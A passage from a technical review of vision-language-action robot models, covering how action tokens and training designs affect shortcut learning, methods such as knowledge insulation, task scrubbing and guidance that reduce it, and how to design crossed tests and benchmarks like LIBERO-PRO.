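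Dong and colleagues also claim that using more tokens for each action chunk makes a model more likely to pick up spurious correlations. They tried 8 to 64 tokens per chunk with a smaller SmolVLM2 and found that more tokens led to more overfitting and more scattered internal representations. This evidence is indirect, because they did not add a spurious cue to the data and then break its link to the actions.

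Their attention maps suggest that a tokenizer can also influence what a VLA model attends to. When the tokenizer was trained to match movements with instructions, the model attended to objects named in the instruction. It attended more to habits in the demonstrations, such as usual grasp points, when the tokenizer was trained to match movements with others close in time. But a model can attend to the right object and still move the arm elsewhere, as π0.5 shows.

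Tokens can influence what a model learns even if the finished robot never uses them. In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with a token loss and a flow-matching expert, then used only the expert to control the robot. They argue that if the tokens are arbitrary codes, the token loss pulls the backbone towards the geometry of movements and away from the meaning of words and images. Models trained with tokens designed to match a VLM's representations scored 85.9 for grounding and 69.25 for long tasks, compared with 75.7 and 61.0 for models trained with FAST. The study comes from X Square Robot, which developed the tokenizer.

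### How training on tokens can protect the backbone

Physical Intelligence found that a continuous action expert can harm instruction following more than action tokens do. In one example from *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. The company's explanation is that the expert starts with random weights, so its errors early in training cause large, unhelpful updates to the backbone that disrupt what the VLM has already learned.

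Knowledge insulation stops the expert's errors from changing the backbone. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and answer ordinary questions about images, while the expert learns continuous movements from the backbone's internal activations. Suppose the backbone computes h = wx and the expert predicts eh, where w and e are weights. Normally, an error in the prediction changes both weights. Knowledge insulation replaces h with sg(h) ("stop gradient"), which has the same value but a derivative of zero, so the error changes only e. The token loss still changes w. The expert and the FAST tokens cannot attend to each other, so neither can copy the other's answer.

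The backbone needs the token loss because its original training included no robot movements. When the researchers froze the backbone and trained only the expert, the robot failed every attempt to fold a shirt.

Researchers retrained several designs on the same data for one kind of robot and compared them on a table-clearing task. One design, Transfusion, generates continuous movements with the backbone's own weights and adds only small input and output layers.

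| Design | How it learns movements | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | flow matching, with a new expert | poor |
| π0-FAST | tokens | good |
| Transfusion | flow matching in the backbone itself | better than π0 |
| Knowledge insulation | tokens in the backbone, flow matching in a separate expert | good |

Transfusion produces continuous outputs but follows instructions better than π0, which suggests that the new weights do more harm than the continuous outputs themselves. *When Listening Becomes Easier* supports this, reporting that SmolVLA's shortcut rate rises sharply with an untrained action expert.

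Adding ordinary image-and-text data also let a model follow instructions well, even if the expert's corrections reached the backbone. Stulp and colleagues describe π0-FAST, the two training phases of π0.5 and knowledge insulation as successive solutions to the loss of instruction following in π0. They compare this loss to a tennis player who practises her backhand and gets worse at understanding her trainer.

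The benefits of knowledge insulation are clearer in some tests than in others. On tabletop tasks from DROID, it scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On the table-clearing task, however, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as the insulated model. The researchers also acknowledge that the insulated model sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data, which protecting the backbone does not remove.

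Training on tokens also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its language ability. In the tests by Hancock and colleagues, OpenVLA scored 0 on TextVQA, while its original backbone scored 42.5. π0.5, which was trained on both tokens and image-and-text data, scored 10.0. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on robot data largely erases a VLM's original abilities, whether the model generates actions as tokens or by flow matching. The format may matter less than how much of the backbone changes and what other data the model is trained on.

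### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could settle the question by attaching different action heads to copies of one VLM with no earlier robot training. One copy would predict actions as rare tokens, another as ordinary digits, a third as continuous values by regression and a fourth as continuous values by flow matching. All four would predict action chunks of the same length and train on the same demonstrations, in which a cue such as the camera angle predicts the task. The researchers would then break the link between cue and task and record where the gripper goes.

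To test whether the token format itself causes shortcuts, researchers would have to compare token-based and flow-matching models that succeed equally often on ordinary tests, because a flow-matching model might have learned less after the same number of training steps. They would also need a second flow-matching model whose action expert had first trained on a frozen backbone, to separate the effect of continuous outputs from the effect of the expert's random initial weights.

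If tokens cause shortcuts, both token models should follow the cue more often than the continuous models. If only the model with rare tokens does, the cause is the unfamiliar symbols. Similar rates for every head would suggest that the shortcuts come from the data, and a high rate only for the flow-matching model with a randomly initialized expert would suggest that they come from the new weights.

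Several studies already contain parts of this design.

| Study | What it kept the same | What it varied | What it lacks for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | backbone and robot data | four action heads | crossed tests |
| *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* | robot data | action head and route of the corrections | a cue of known strength |
| Hancock and colleagues | backbone, data and training | symbols for the digits | a continuous head and a controlled cue |
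| Li and colleagues | backbone, data and training | tokenizer | a continuous head and crossed tests |
| Zhang and colleagues, π0 and π0-FAST | backbone and LIBERO demonstrations | action format | matched robot training before LIBERO |

Among training studies, Yi and colleagues come closest to testing whether the token format itself causes shortcuts. Running their four models in crossed tests would be a useful start, but one training run per head might not be enough. For SmolVLA with an untrained action expert, shortcut rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If rates for the four models varied as much, researchers would need about 30 runs per head for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

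## Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Recording new demonstrations that break the link between cue and task removes the cause of a shortcut. But new recordings are expensive, and laboratories already have large datasets in which cues and tasks are strongly linked. Several groups have therefore looked for remedies that work with existing data, either by changing how the model is trained or by correcting the robot's movements as it runs, without changing the trained model.

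### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

If a policy follows instructions, someone who watches the arm should be able to guess what it was told to do. LangForce, a training method by Lian and colleagues, turns this idea into a score. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and a movement a,

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v).

The left side compares how probable the movement is with and without the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals how much seeing the movement helps in guessing the instruction. Suppose people at one counter ask for the spoon and the mug equally often, so p(ℓ | v) is 0.5. If a movement towards the mug raises the probability of "pick up the mug" to 0.9, it scores ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A movement that is equally common under both instructions scores zero.

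If the instruction at a counter never varies, p(ℓ | v) is 1 and no movement can score above zero. The objective can only make a model use information already in the demonstrations.

To compute both sides, LangForce inserts 64 learned tokens into the VLM's input and passes only their activations to a flow-matching action head. The VLM processes its input from left to right, so the tokens can draw on only the image when placed before the instruction, but on the image and the instruction when placed after it. Training uses both orders with the same weights. The robot uses only the second order, so the method adds no delay at run time.

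The loss in the paper differs from the formula in that it rewards the VLM for predicting the instruction from both the image and the learned tokens that precede the instruction. Those tokens depend only on the image, so they give the VLM no information about the instruction beyond what the image provides. In practice, this term is an ordinary language-modelling loss, and part of its benefit may be that continued training on text preserves the backbone's language skills. This would fit Lian and colleagues' observation that, after robot training, their baseline model answered a mathematical question with gibberish, while the LangForce model solved it.

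On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The learned tokens alone brought it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new training objective. Success at putting an eggplant in a basket rose by 25 points, but success at stacking blocks, which depends more on precision, rose by only four. On a real arm, the model placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the baseline. With a block of a colour absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the baseline. Performance improved overall, but none of these tests deliberately breaks a known correlation.

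### Learning to move before learning what to do

BayesVLA, by Xu and colleagues, builds the division between image and instruction into the policy itself:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_prior(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a).

The prior assigns probabilities to movements that make sense in the scene, and the likelihood L measures how well each one fits the instruction. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.7 to grasping the spoon and 0.3 to grasping the mug. If the instruction is "pick up the mug" and L is 0.1 for the spoon and 0.9 for the mug, the products are 0.07 and 0.27. Normalizing them gives grasping the mug a probability of about 0.79.

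The prior for approaching an object is AnyGrasp, a network pretrained to find graspable places on all kinds of objects. It proposes grasps on the mug even if every demonstration in that kitchen used the spoon. A diffusion model handles the movement after contact. Xu and colleagues report that this design generalises better than existing methods to unseen instructions, objects and surroundings. However, splitting every task at the moment of contact makes the design hard to apply to large, varied datasets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper on APT.

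APT (action expert pretraining) drops this split but keeps the order of learning. The first stage freezes the VLM and trains the action expert on half of the data to predict movements from images alone. The second stage adds a new attention layer after each existing one, gives the expert access to the instruction and trains the whole model on all the data.

Training on images alone in the first stage can help reduce a model's dependence on images because it limits the damage that an untrained action expert can do to the backbone, a problem that knowledge insulation also addresses. After this stage, the expert can already produce sensible movements, so its early errors are smaller and it mainly has to learn which movement matches the words.

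An ablation by Xu and colleagues supports this account. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with random layouts and camera angles, they varied whether the expert had its own first stage and whether knowledge insulation shielded the backbone from the expert's errors. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
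|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage, with insulation | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Two stages, with insulation | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Insulation alone made little difference except with unseen containers, where it made results worse. The two-stage models did better in every column, with or without insulation. On a real arm, APT succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials and π0.5 in 63. When one instruction contained two tasks, such as filling a storage box and then putting a pepper on a plate, π0.5 usually kept putting things in the box, while APT often completed both tasks.

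Xu and colleagues also compared APT with LangForce on the LIBERO-PRO tests that swap objects or give new requests in unchanged scenes. The table shows success rates averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Model | Swapped objects | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| LangForce | 8% | 23% |
| APT | 32% | 33% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at new requests and much worse at finding swapped objects. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce ties movements so closely to words that the model makes too little use of the visual information it needs to adapt to a new layout.

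APT's advantage in this table is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same two kinds of test, APT completed 30.9% of new requests, hardly more than the 29.6% for π0.5, and it did worse than π0.5 with swapped objects (18.8% compared with 31.7%). The two sets of results differ most for π0.5, which completed about 1% of new requests in one laboratory and 30% in the other. The two groups may have used different fine-tuned versions of the model or different versions of the benchmark. The ablation is better evidence for pretraining the action expert, because all four of its models share a design and came from the same laboratory.

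### Task scrubbing

Task scrubbing, the method proposed in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, makes the task harder to infer from the image. During training, a small classifier is trained to identify the task from the average of the visual tokens that enter the VLM. The classifier learns in the usual way, but the software reverses the sign of its gradients before they reach the visual part of the network, so that part changes in ways that make the task harder to identify.

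For a weight in the visual part, the correction follows

g_action − w · g_task,

where g_action is the gradient of the imitation loss, g_task is the gradient of the classifier's loss and w sets the strength of scrubbing. Suppose g_action is 0.2, g_task is 0.6 and w is 0.5. The result is −0.1. Training would normally lower this weight to improve the movement, but it now raises it, because lowering it would help the classifier even more.

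SmolVLA normally trains with a frozen visual encoder, so the reversed gradient has no encoder weights to update. For such models, the method adds a small trainable adapter whose output starts at zero.

The table shows the effect of scrubbing in the test with the largest difference in camera angle. Each cell gives the percentage before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Crossed tests: success | Crossed tests: shortcut | Familiar combinations: success |
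|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

After scrubbing, MiniVLA still outputs action tokens but no longer relies on the camera angle. Using action tokens evidently does not require a model to rely on that cue.

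π0.5 responded least well. Two of its three training runs lost the shortcut, but the third still followed the camera angle in about 90% of crossed trials. In the test with coloured backgrounds, its success on familiar combinations fell from 97 to 57%. SmolVLA lost only three points there, and its success in crossed trials rose from 5 to 86%.

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 followed the cup colour and the towel instead of the instruction in every crossed trial on the real robot. After scrubbing, it completed the requested task in every crossed trial. These figures come from a single training run, but a change from 0 to 100% over 40 trials is too large to be due to chance variation between trials.

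Scrubbing does not delete the cue. The classifier's accuracy falls to chance or below during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished network can still identify the task from the image. The researchers conclude that the policy comes to depend on the instruction because the visual representation keeps changing during training while the instruction stays the same.

The method adds little computation, but it needs a task label for every demonstration and a suitable value of w. The values ranged from 0.175 to 12, depending on the model and setting. The researchers chose most of them using results from the crossed test, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. A developer who does not know which cue to cross cannot tune the method this way, and the paper does not show how to choose w from ordinary data. The experiments also involved only two tasks at a time.

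### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance (CAG), by Fang and colleagues, corrects the movement of a finished model. The software computes one movement from the image and the instruction, a_full, and another from the image alone, a_vision. It then sends the robot

a = a_vision + ω(a_full − a_vision).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary movement. A larger ω amplifies whatever difference the instruction made.

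Suppose the model would move the gripper 4 cm towards the familiar object if given only the image, but 1 cm if also given the instruction. The instruction shifts the movement by −3 cm. Setting ω = 2 doubles this shift, giving 4 + 2 × (1 − 4) = −2, so the gripper moves 2 cm away from the familiar object.

Neither prediction was a movement away from that object. The formula extrapolates beyond both, on the assumption that a larger shift in the right direction is still right. The requested object may well lie that way, but the gripper could also move toward an empty part of the counter or hit something. Classifier-free guidance on discrete actions is safer in this respect, because it reweights movements that the model already considers possible. CAG adjusts the numbers that the action head outputs, so Fang and colleagues can use it with any action head, but the formula includes no check that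 the new movement is plausible.

The researchers found that a moderate ω reduced shortcuts, but a large one made manipulation less accurate. They chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene.

The vision-only movement can come from the same model with the instruction removed or from a second model trained without instructions. Using the second model worked better, and the table shows its effect on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of unfamiliar tasks in familiar scenes.

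| Model | Requested task, without CAG | Requested task, with CAG | Familiar task, without CAG | Familiar task, with CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |

CAG stops the robot from doing the wrong task much more often than it gets the robot to do the right one. With π0, the robot performed the familiar task 19 points less often, but success at the requested task rose by less than one point. In many trials, the robot evidently went from completing the wrong task to completing neither. That may be preferable if the wrong task is dangerous, but it would not make the robot much more useful.

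Fang and colleagues also compared guidance with extra data on a real arm. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four less familiar tasks. The table shows their combined results for the four tasks, with ten trials per task.

| Demonstrations per less familiar task | Successes without CAG | Successes with CAG |
|---|---|---|
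| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance did, and the two together helped more than either alone. Without any demonstrations, only one of the four tasks improved. Fang and colleagues note that guidance cannot create a skill the policy lacks.

Computing two movements raised the time per action chunk from 80 milliseconds to about 130. The version with a second model also needs almost twice the graphics memory and took around three hours to train for LIBERO on eight high-end graphics cards.

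### Separating the two effects of an instruction

CAG treats everything the instruction contributes as helpful. In π0.5, however, the instruction both helps the arm find an object and pulls the arm towards the place where that object used to be. Pathway-separated guidance (PSG), by Zhang and colleagues, amplifies the first effect and removes the second.

At each flow-matching step, the action expert predicts a direction v. PSG computes this direction two more times. In one of these computations, it stops the main camera's image tokens from attending to the object names in the instruction, which gives v_no-grounding. In the other, it stops the action positions from attending to the instruction, which gives v_no-direct. The corrected direction is

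v + 5(v − v_no-grounding) − (v − v_no-direct).

Suppose a butter dish has moved to the right, and positive numbers mean movement to the right. The normal prediction is −2, towards the dish's old place. The prediction would be −3 without grounding, so grounding contributes +1. It would be +0.5 without the direct route, so that route contributes −2.5. PSG adds five times grounding's contribution to the normal prediction and subtracts the direct route's contribution. The result is −2 + 5 × 1 − (−2.5) = 5.5, so the arm moves right.

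CAG could make matters worse here. If the model predicts −1 without any instruction, the instruction as a whole contributes −1, and CAG with ω = 1.5 changes the movement from −2 to −2.5. Zhang and colleagues observed this with a can of alphabet soup that had been moved, with butter now in its old place. π0.5 reached the can 21 times out of 50 without CAG but only 5 times with it, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter.

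In the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO, PSG raised π0.5's success with swapped objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. With PSG, the model reached a moved milk carton in 46 of 50 trials, whereas the unmodified model never reached it. RSS also strengthens the influence of the instruction, but it requires training. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of several methods on broader tests. The LIBERO-Plus results cover only the part of that benchmark that changes the layout.

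| Method | Swapped objects | New requests | LIBERO-Plus layout | Ordinary LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 29.6 | 32.1 | 75.9 | 87.7 |
| π0.5 with PSG | 44.7 | 34.3 | 82.5 | 95.2 |
| APT | 18.8 | 30.9 | 76.7 | 96.1 |
| RSS | 46.1 | 37.1 | 85.4 | 96.6 |

PSG brings π0.5 close to RSS without further training, but slightly lowers performance on ordinary tasks. CAG lowers it by nine points, which conflicts with Fang and colleagues' conclusion from real-arm trials that guidance preserves performance on familiar tasks. Those trials used a separately trained vision-only model, whereas Zhang and colleagues obtained the vision-only prediction by giving π0.5 itself an empty instruction. π0.5 reacts strongly to empty instructions, so this prediction may be a poor estimate of the action implied by the image alone.

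PSG still fails on more than half of the swapped objects. When the target had moved more than 30 cm to an empty place, PSG raised the share of targets that the gripper reached from 24% to 50%, but success rose only from 6% to 13%. Replacing the grounding term with a push in the true direction of the target raised the share reached to 81%, so the model's own estimate of the target's position is useful but often too weak or inaccurate. PSG has no useful signal to amplify for objects that π0.5 cannot match to their names, such as the barbecue sauce.

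The method triples the action expert's work and needs one more pass through the backbone for each chunk. It also requires access to the network's attention, so customers of a closed robot service could not add it themselves. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 on 11 tasks, using starting positions that also appear in the final evaluation, so a test on new scenes might show a smaller gain. They tested the method only in simulation.

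### Comparing the scene with a copy that lacks the object

Policy contrastive decoding needs no access to the network. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, give the policy the camera image o and an altered copy ô from which software has erased the target object. They then score every possible movement as

π(a | o, ℓ) · [π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ)]^α.

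If a movement is just as probable when the object is erased from the image, it probably depends on something else in the picture or on a memorised position. For example, OpenVLA might give a probability of 0.6 to reaching left, a learned shortcut, and 0.4 to reaching right, where the spoon is. With the spoon erased, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The two sets of probabilities are then combined into scores, with α controlling how strongly the erased image affects the result. At α = 0.8, the best setting for OpenVLA, left scores 0.48 and right scores 0.70, so the arm reaches right.

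An object detector finds the target in the first image, a second network tracks it, and a third replaces it with background. A flow-matching or diffusion policy outputs movements without probabilities, so Wu and colleagues sample 24 movements and estimate the probabilities from their distribution. They treat the numbers in each movement as independent, so their method could combine parts of incompatible movements, a problem that single-pass discrete heads can also have.

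In SIMPLER, the method raised OpenVLA's average success over nine tasks from 16.8% to 25.3% and π0's from 63.9% to 69.6%. Wu and colleagues report these as relative gains of 50.6% and 8.9%. On a real arm, they report a relative gain of 108% for π0 over six tasks, each with only ten demonstrations. In cube stacking, successes rose from one to two in 20 trials. The tasks took 24% longer on average.

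Performance also fell less with the method when the researchers changed the brightness, table texture or object arrangement, or added distracting objects. None of these changes paired an instruction with a cue for a different task, so the trials show greater robustness but don't measure how often the policy followed a shortcut. The method also relies on the detector for part of the grounding. If the detector marks the mug when the target is the spoon, the correction will favour movements that depend on the mug.

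### What invariance can remove

Another approach is to train a model for invariance, meaning that certain changes in the image don't affect its output. Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), by Kim and colleagues, creates several versions of each recording that differ in viewpoint, surroundings, camera and image quality. One encoder learns to give all versions of a recording a similar internal code, and a second learns to encode the differences between them. The policy learns to predict the first encoder's code for the near future and bases its movement partly on that prediction. An additional training loss discourages the policy from using the second encoder's code.

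In the swapped-viewpoint test, DILL lowered the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised the success rate from 0% to 58%. Kim and colleagues also tested it on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes a model with the same policy design and altered recordings but without DILL's objectives.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
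| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| Same design without DILL | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |

DILL has a higher average than OpenVLA-OFT over the four kinds of change, but only because it does much better with a changed camera and with noise. It does worse in the original scenes and under changes in lighting or background. Invariance probably did not cause the weaker result in the original scenes, because the same design without DILL does equally poorly there. Within this design, DILL improved robustness with almost no loss of performance in the original scenes.

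Training a model to ignore a detail does not always help, because the same detail can be irrelevant to one task and essential to another. Suppose a developer wants a robot to work under any lighting and trains it on pictures with randomly altered colours. If the alterations are strong enough to make a red cup look blue, the model learns to respond to red and blue cups in the same way. It may then be robust to changes in lighting, but it can no longer follow an instruction to pick up the red cup. Tests that change only the lighting would not reveal this problem, so the developer would also have to test instructions that identify the target by colour.

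Viewpoint poses a similar difficulty because the network needs it to locate objects. A model should ignore the viewpoint when it selects the task but use it when it computes the movement. Making the model completely invariant to viewpoint would remove information it needs to compute the movement.

Task scrubbing has a related risk when the tasks use different objects. If only the soup task shows a can of soup, the can identifies the task as reliably as a coloured background does. Scrubbing then makes both harder to recognise, because the reversed gradient does not distinguish a misleading cue from the object the robot has to find. The information that survives in the finished network suggests that the damage may be limited, but the experiments with two tasks are not enough to settle this.

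### Cues that nobody has named

DILL's developers have to choose in advance which changes the model should ignore. Task scrubbing needs no description of the cue, because the classifier can use any visual feature that identifies the task. The researchers used one value of w for the camera angle in simulation and for cup colour and a towel on the real robot, but the coloured backgrounds in the second simulation required different values.

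This shows that the procedure works for more than one cue. But each time, the model trained on demonstrations containing the cue the researchers later tested. They did not check whether a model scrubbed in one setting also resists a different cue from later fine-tuning.

Scrubbing also targets only features that distinguish one task from another, so the classifier would not penalise an instruction shortcut. Making the model depend more on language might even reinforce it. The crossed tests in *When Listening Becomes Easier* would not detect this shortcut, because they did not move objects to new places.

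The results for LangForce and CAG suggest that this concern is realistic. Both improved the response to new requests but did worse than π0.5 when objects changed places. A developer who tested only new requests would conclude that either method had made the robot better at following instructions. RSS improved on π0.5 in both kinds of test, so improving one result does not have to worsen the other. But RSS still failed in more than half of the trials with swapped objects and in almost two thirds of those with new requests.

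## Designing tests that expose shortcuts

A good test plan starts from the training data. The tester identifies cues that the model could have relied on instead of learning the task, then sets up scenes in which following each cue would produce a different movement from the one requested.

### A plan for one kitchen task

Suppose a laboratory recorded 200 demonstrations at a kitchen counter, half for "put the spoon on the towel" and half for "put the mug on the towel". Both objects were in view every time, with the spoon at the left end and the mug at the right. A tester lists the factors that could influence the arm and counts how often each factor's values occurred with each instruction.

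| Factor | With "spoon" | With "mug" | Information about the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the requested object | left in 100 | right in 100 | 1 bit |
| Camera | left in 100 | right in 100 | 1 bit |
| Background | blue tiles in 90, white in 10 | blue tiles in 10, white in 90 | 0.53 bits |
| Lighting | daylight in 50, lamp in 50 | daylight in 50, lamp in 50 | 0 bits |
| Look of the objects | steel spoon, red mug | steel spoon, red mug | 0 bits |

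The last column gives the mutual information between factor and instruction. A value of 1 bit means the factor is enough to identify the instruction, and 0 means it carries no information about it. Here the camera and the background could support a scene shortcut, and the fixed places could support an instruction shortcut. Lighting varied independently of the task, so the tester only has to check that the robot still succeeds under both lights and perhaps a new one.

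The objects' appearance also carries 0 bits of information, but only because it never varied in training. A policy trained on a single red mug may have learned to reach for anything red. To check, the tester can put a red bowl beside a blue mug and see which one the policy reaches for.

The crossed tests change the linked factors. The table shows them for the instruction "put the spoon on the towel".

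| Test | Spoon's place | Camera | Background | Grounded policy reaches | Policy that follows the cue reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | left | left | blue | left | left |
| Camera crossed | left | right | blue | left | right |
| Background crossed | left | left | white | left | right |
| Objects exchanged | right | left | blue | right | left |
| Objects exchanged, camera crossed | right | right | blue | right | left or right |

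The combination produced by crossing the background appeared in only 10 demonstrations, and the other crossed combinations appeared in none. But each single value in the table did appear in the demonstrations, so if the arm goes to the mug when the camera is on the right, an unfamiliar viewpoint cannot be the reason.

The last row shows why it is risky to start by changing several things at once. A policy that has learned to reach right whenever the camera is on the right would find the spoon there by accident. Each cue therefore needs its own test before the tester combines them. Every test must also run with both instructions, because an arm that always reaches left would otherwise pass three of the five.

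Six factors with two values each have 64 combinations, so running 20 trials of each would take 1,280 trials. A balanced selection of eight combinations can include all four pairings of values for any two factors and needs only 160 trials. But it cannot always separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of two others, so a surprising failure needs follow-up tests. Emukpere and colleagues recommend widening the range of object positions in steps, as they did in their study, to find where a policy starts to fail.

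A published classification can help a tester notice a missing factor. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Gao, Belkhale and colleagues distinguish visual, semantic and behavioural generalisation, according to whether a change affects what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the arm has to move. A new wall colour is purely visual, while moving the spoon changes both the image and the movement. Using a benchmark based on the BridgeV2 dataset, they found that current VLA models had trouble with several kinds of semantic change despite their web pretraining. The classification is general, so the factors a tester should cross still depend on which ones occurred together in the demonstrations.

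Software can also search for instructions that nobody on the team thought of. Karnik, Hong and colleagues, in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), used a VLM to write difficult instructions that suited the scene, and the robot models they tested failed or behaved unsafely on them. Such a search selects for failure, so its failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The search also needs to include requests for other objects, such as the mug, because a policy that ignores language can do the spoon task however the instruction is worded.

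### What to record besides success

A success rate measures choosing the object and handling it together, so for each trial the tester should also note which object the gripper touches first, where it first closes, where it ends up and whether the robot completes a different task.

Suppose the tester runs the crossed-camera test 20 times. The gripper first closes on the mug in 12 trials, on the spoon in 5 and elsewhere in 3, and the robot gets the spoon onto the towel 3 times. The 15% success rate is less informative than the 60% of trials in which the gripper chose the mug, the object that matched the camera position. The tester should compare that 60% with the rate in the familiar scene. If the gripper chose the mug in only 1 of 20 trials there, the camera position probably accounts for most of the difference.

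The first object the arm touches may not be the first one the gripper closes on, because the arm may brush against the mug on its way to the spoon. Recording where the gripper closes is also useful when it grasps nothing. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and found that the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. The task was impossible without the bottle, so only the place where the gripper closed could show what the policy had learned. LIBERO-CF scores contact with the requested object separately from success for a similar reason.

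Testers need to set the scoring rules before the trials begin, including how near an object the gripper must close to count as choosing it. If people score the videos, they should not know which cue the test crossed. Developers with access to a model's activations can use action margin to decide which conditions to run first, since it requires only the opening image.

### LIBERO-PRO

Models score almost perfectly on LIBERO, so researchers now usually test them further with two benchmarks named after it. One of these, LIBERO-PRO, changes one of five things at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps objects, and the task test sets a different task in a familiar scene. These two come closest to crossed tests because they recombine mostly familiar elements.

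Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. The benchmark's leaderboard has since grown, and there are now results for several newer models. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) presents a small model trained on rearranged LIBERO demonstrations. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a reasoning model trained on LIBERO, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) tests a VLA model with an added recovery component. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

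| Model | Look of objects | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 97 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 91 | 91 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 53 | 21 | 1 |
| HABILIS | 72 | 93 | not reported | 18 | 21 |
| Reasoning model | 60 | 73 | not reported | 58 | 57 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 93 | 86 | 59 | 52 |

Averaging these columns hides the failures that matter most here. OpenVLA scores 52% overall but never succeeds when objects change places or the task changes. A policy that replays its training movements can still pass the appearance and wording tests, because neither changes where the arm has to go.

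In the task column, a policy could fail even if it followed its instruction perfectly. When LIBERO-PRO changes a task, it rewrites the instruction inside the task file but leaves the file name unchanged, and according to Singh and Kanjilal, the usual evaluation software takes the instruction from the name. The policy then receives the old instruction while the success check tests for the new goal. The same error would make the wording column meaningless, because the new wording would never reach the policy.

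Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent re-evaluation, reported in a discussion thread, in which π0.5 completed 4% of the changed tasks when given the instruction from the file name and 26% when given the one inside the file. They did not repeat the runs. Xu and colleagues reported that π0.5 completes about 1% of new requests, while Zhang and colleagues reported about 30%. The gap in the re-evaluation is similar, so evaluation software may explain this disagreement better than any difference between fine-tuned models. The comparisons with π0.5 in the last column probably exaggerate the newer models' lead, though 26% would still be well below the results for the reasoning model and RageVLA.

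RageVLA's result on positions has to be interpreted in light of its training data. Its developers, at the company Ragento, generated about 133,000 new trajectories, most of them with every object and fixture in a random place. Uniform placement can produce a swapped layout, so the position test is no longer strictly crossed for this model. The result shows that varied data broke the link between object and place, but it doesn't show that the model can cope with a combination that never occurred in training. The results come from one training run, entirely in simulation.

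RageVLA receives a list of detected objects and their positions alongside the camera images. To check what the policy relies on, Singh and Kanjilal, its developers, gave each object the position of another and left the images unchanged. Success in the original LIBERO layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which would not have happened if the policy merely replayed movements.

LIBERO-PRO also includes scenes in which the target is moved by a set distance. When Singh and Kanjilal tested shifts along one axis of the table, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of trials at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm, 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. But at 35 cm, the target was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 44.5% of all trials at that distance and in 83% of the trials where the task was possible, while π0.5 failed even the possible ones. Testers should confirm that the robot can physically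 do a task before attributing a failure to the policy.

### LIBERO-Plus

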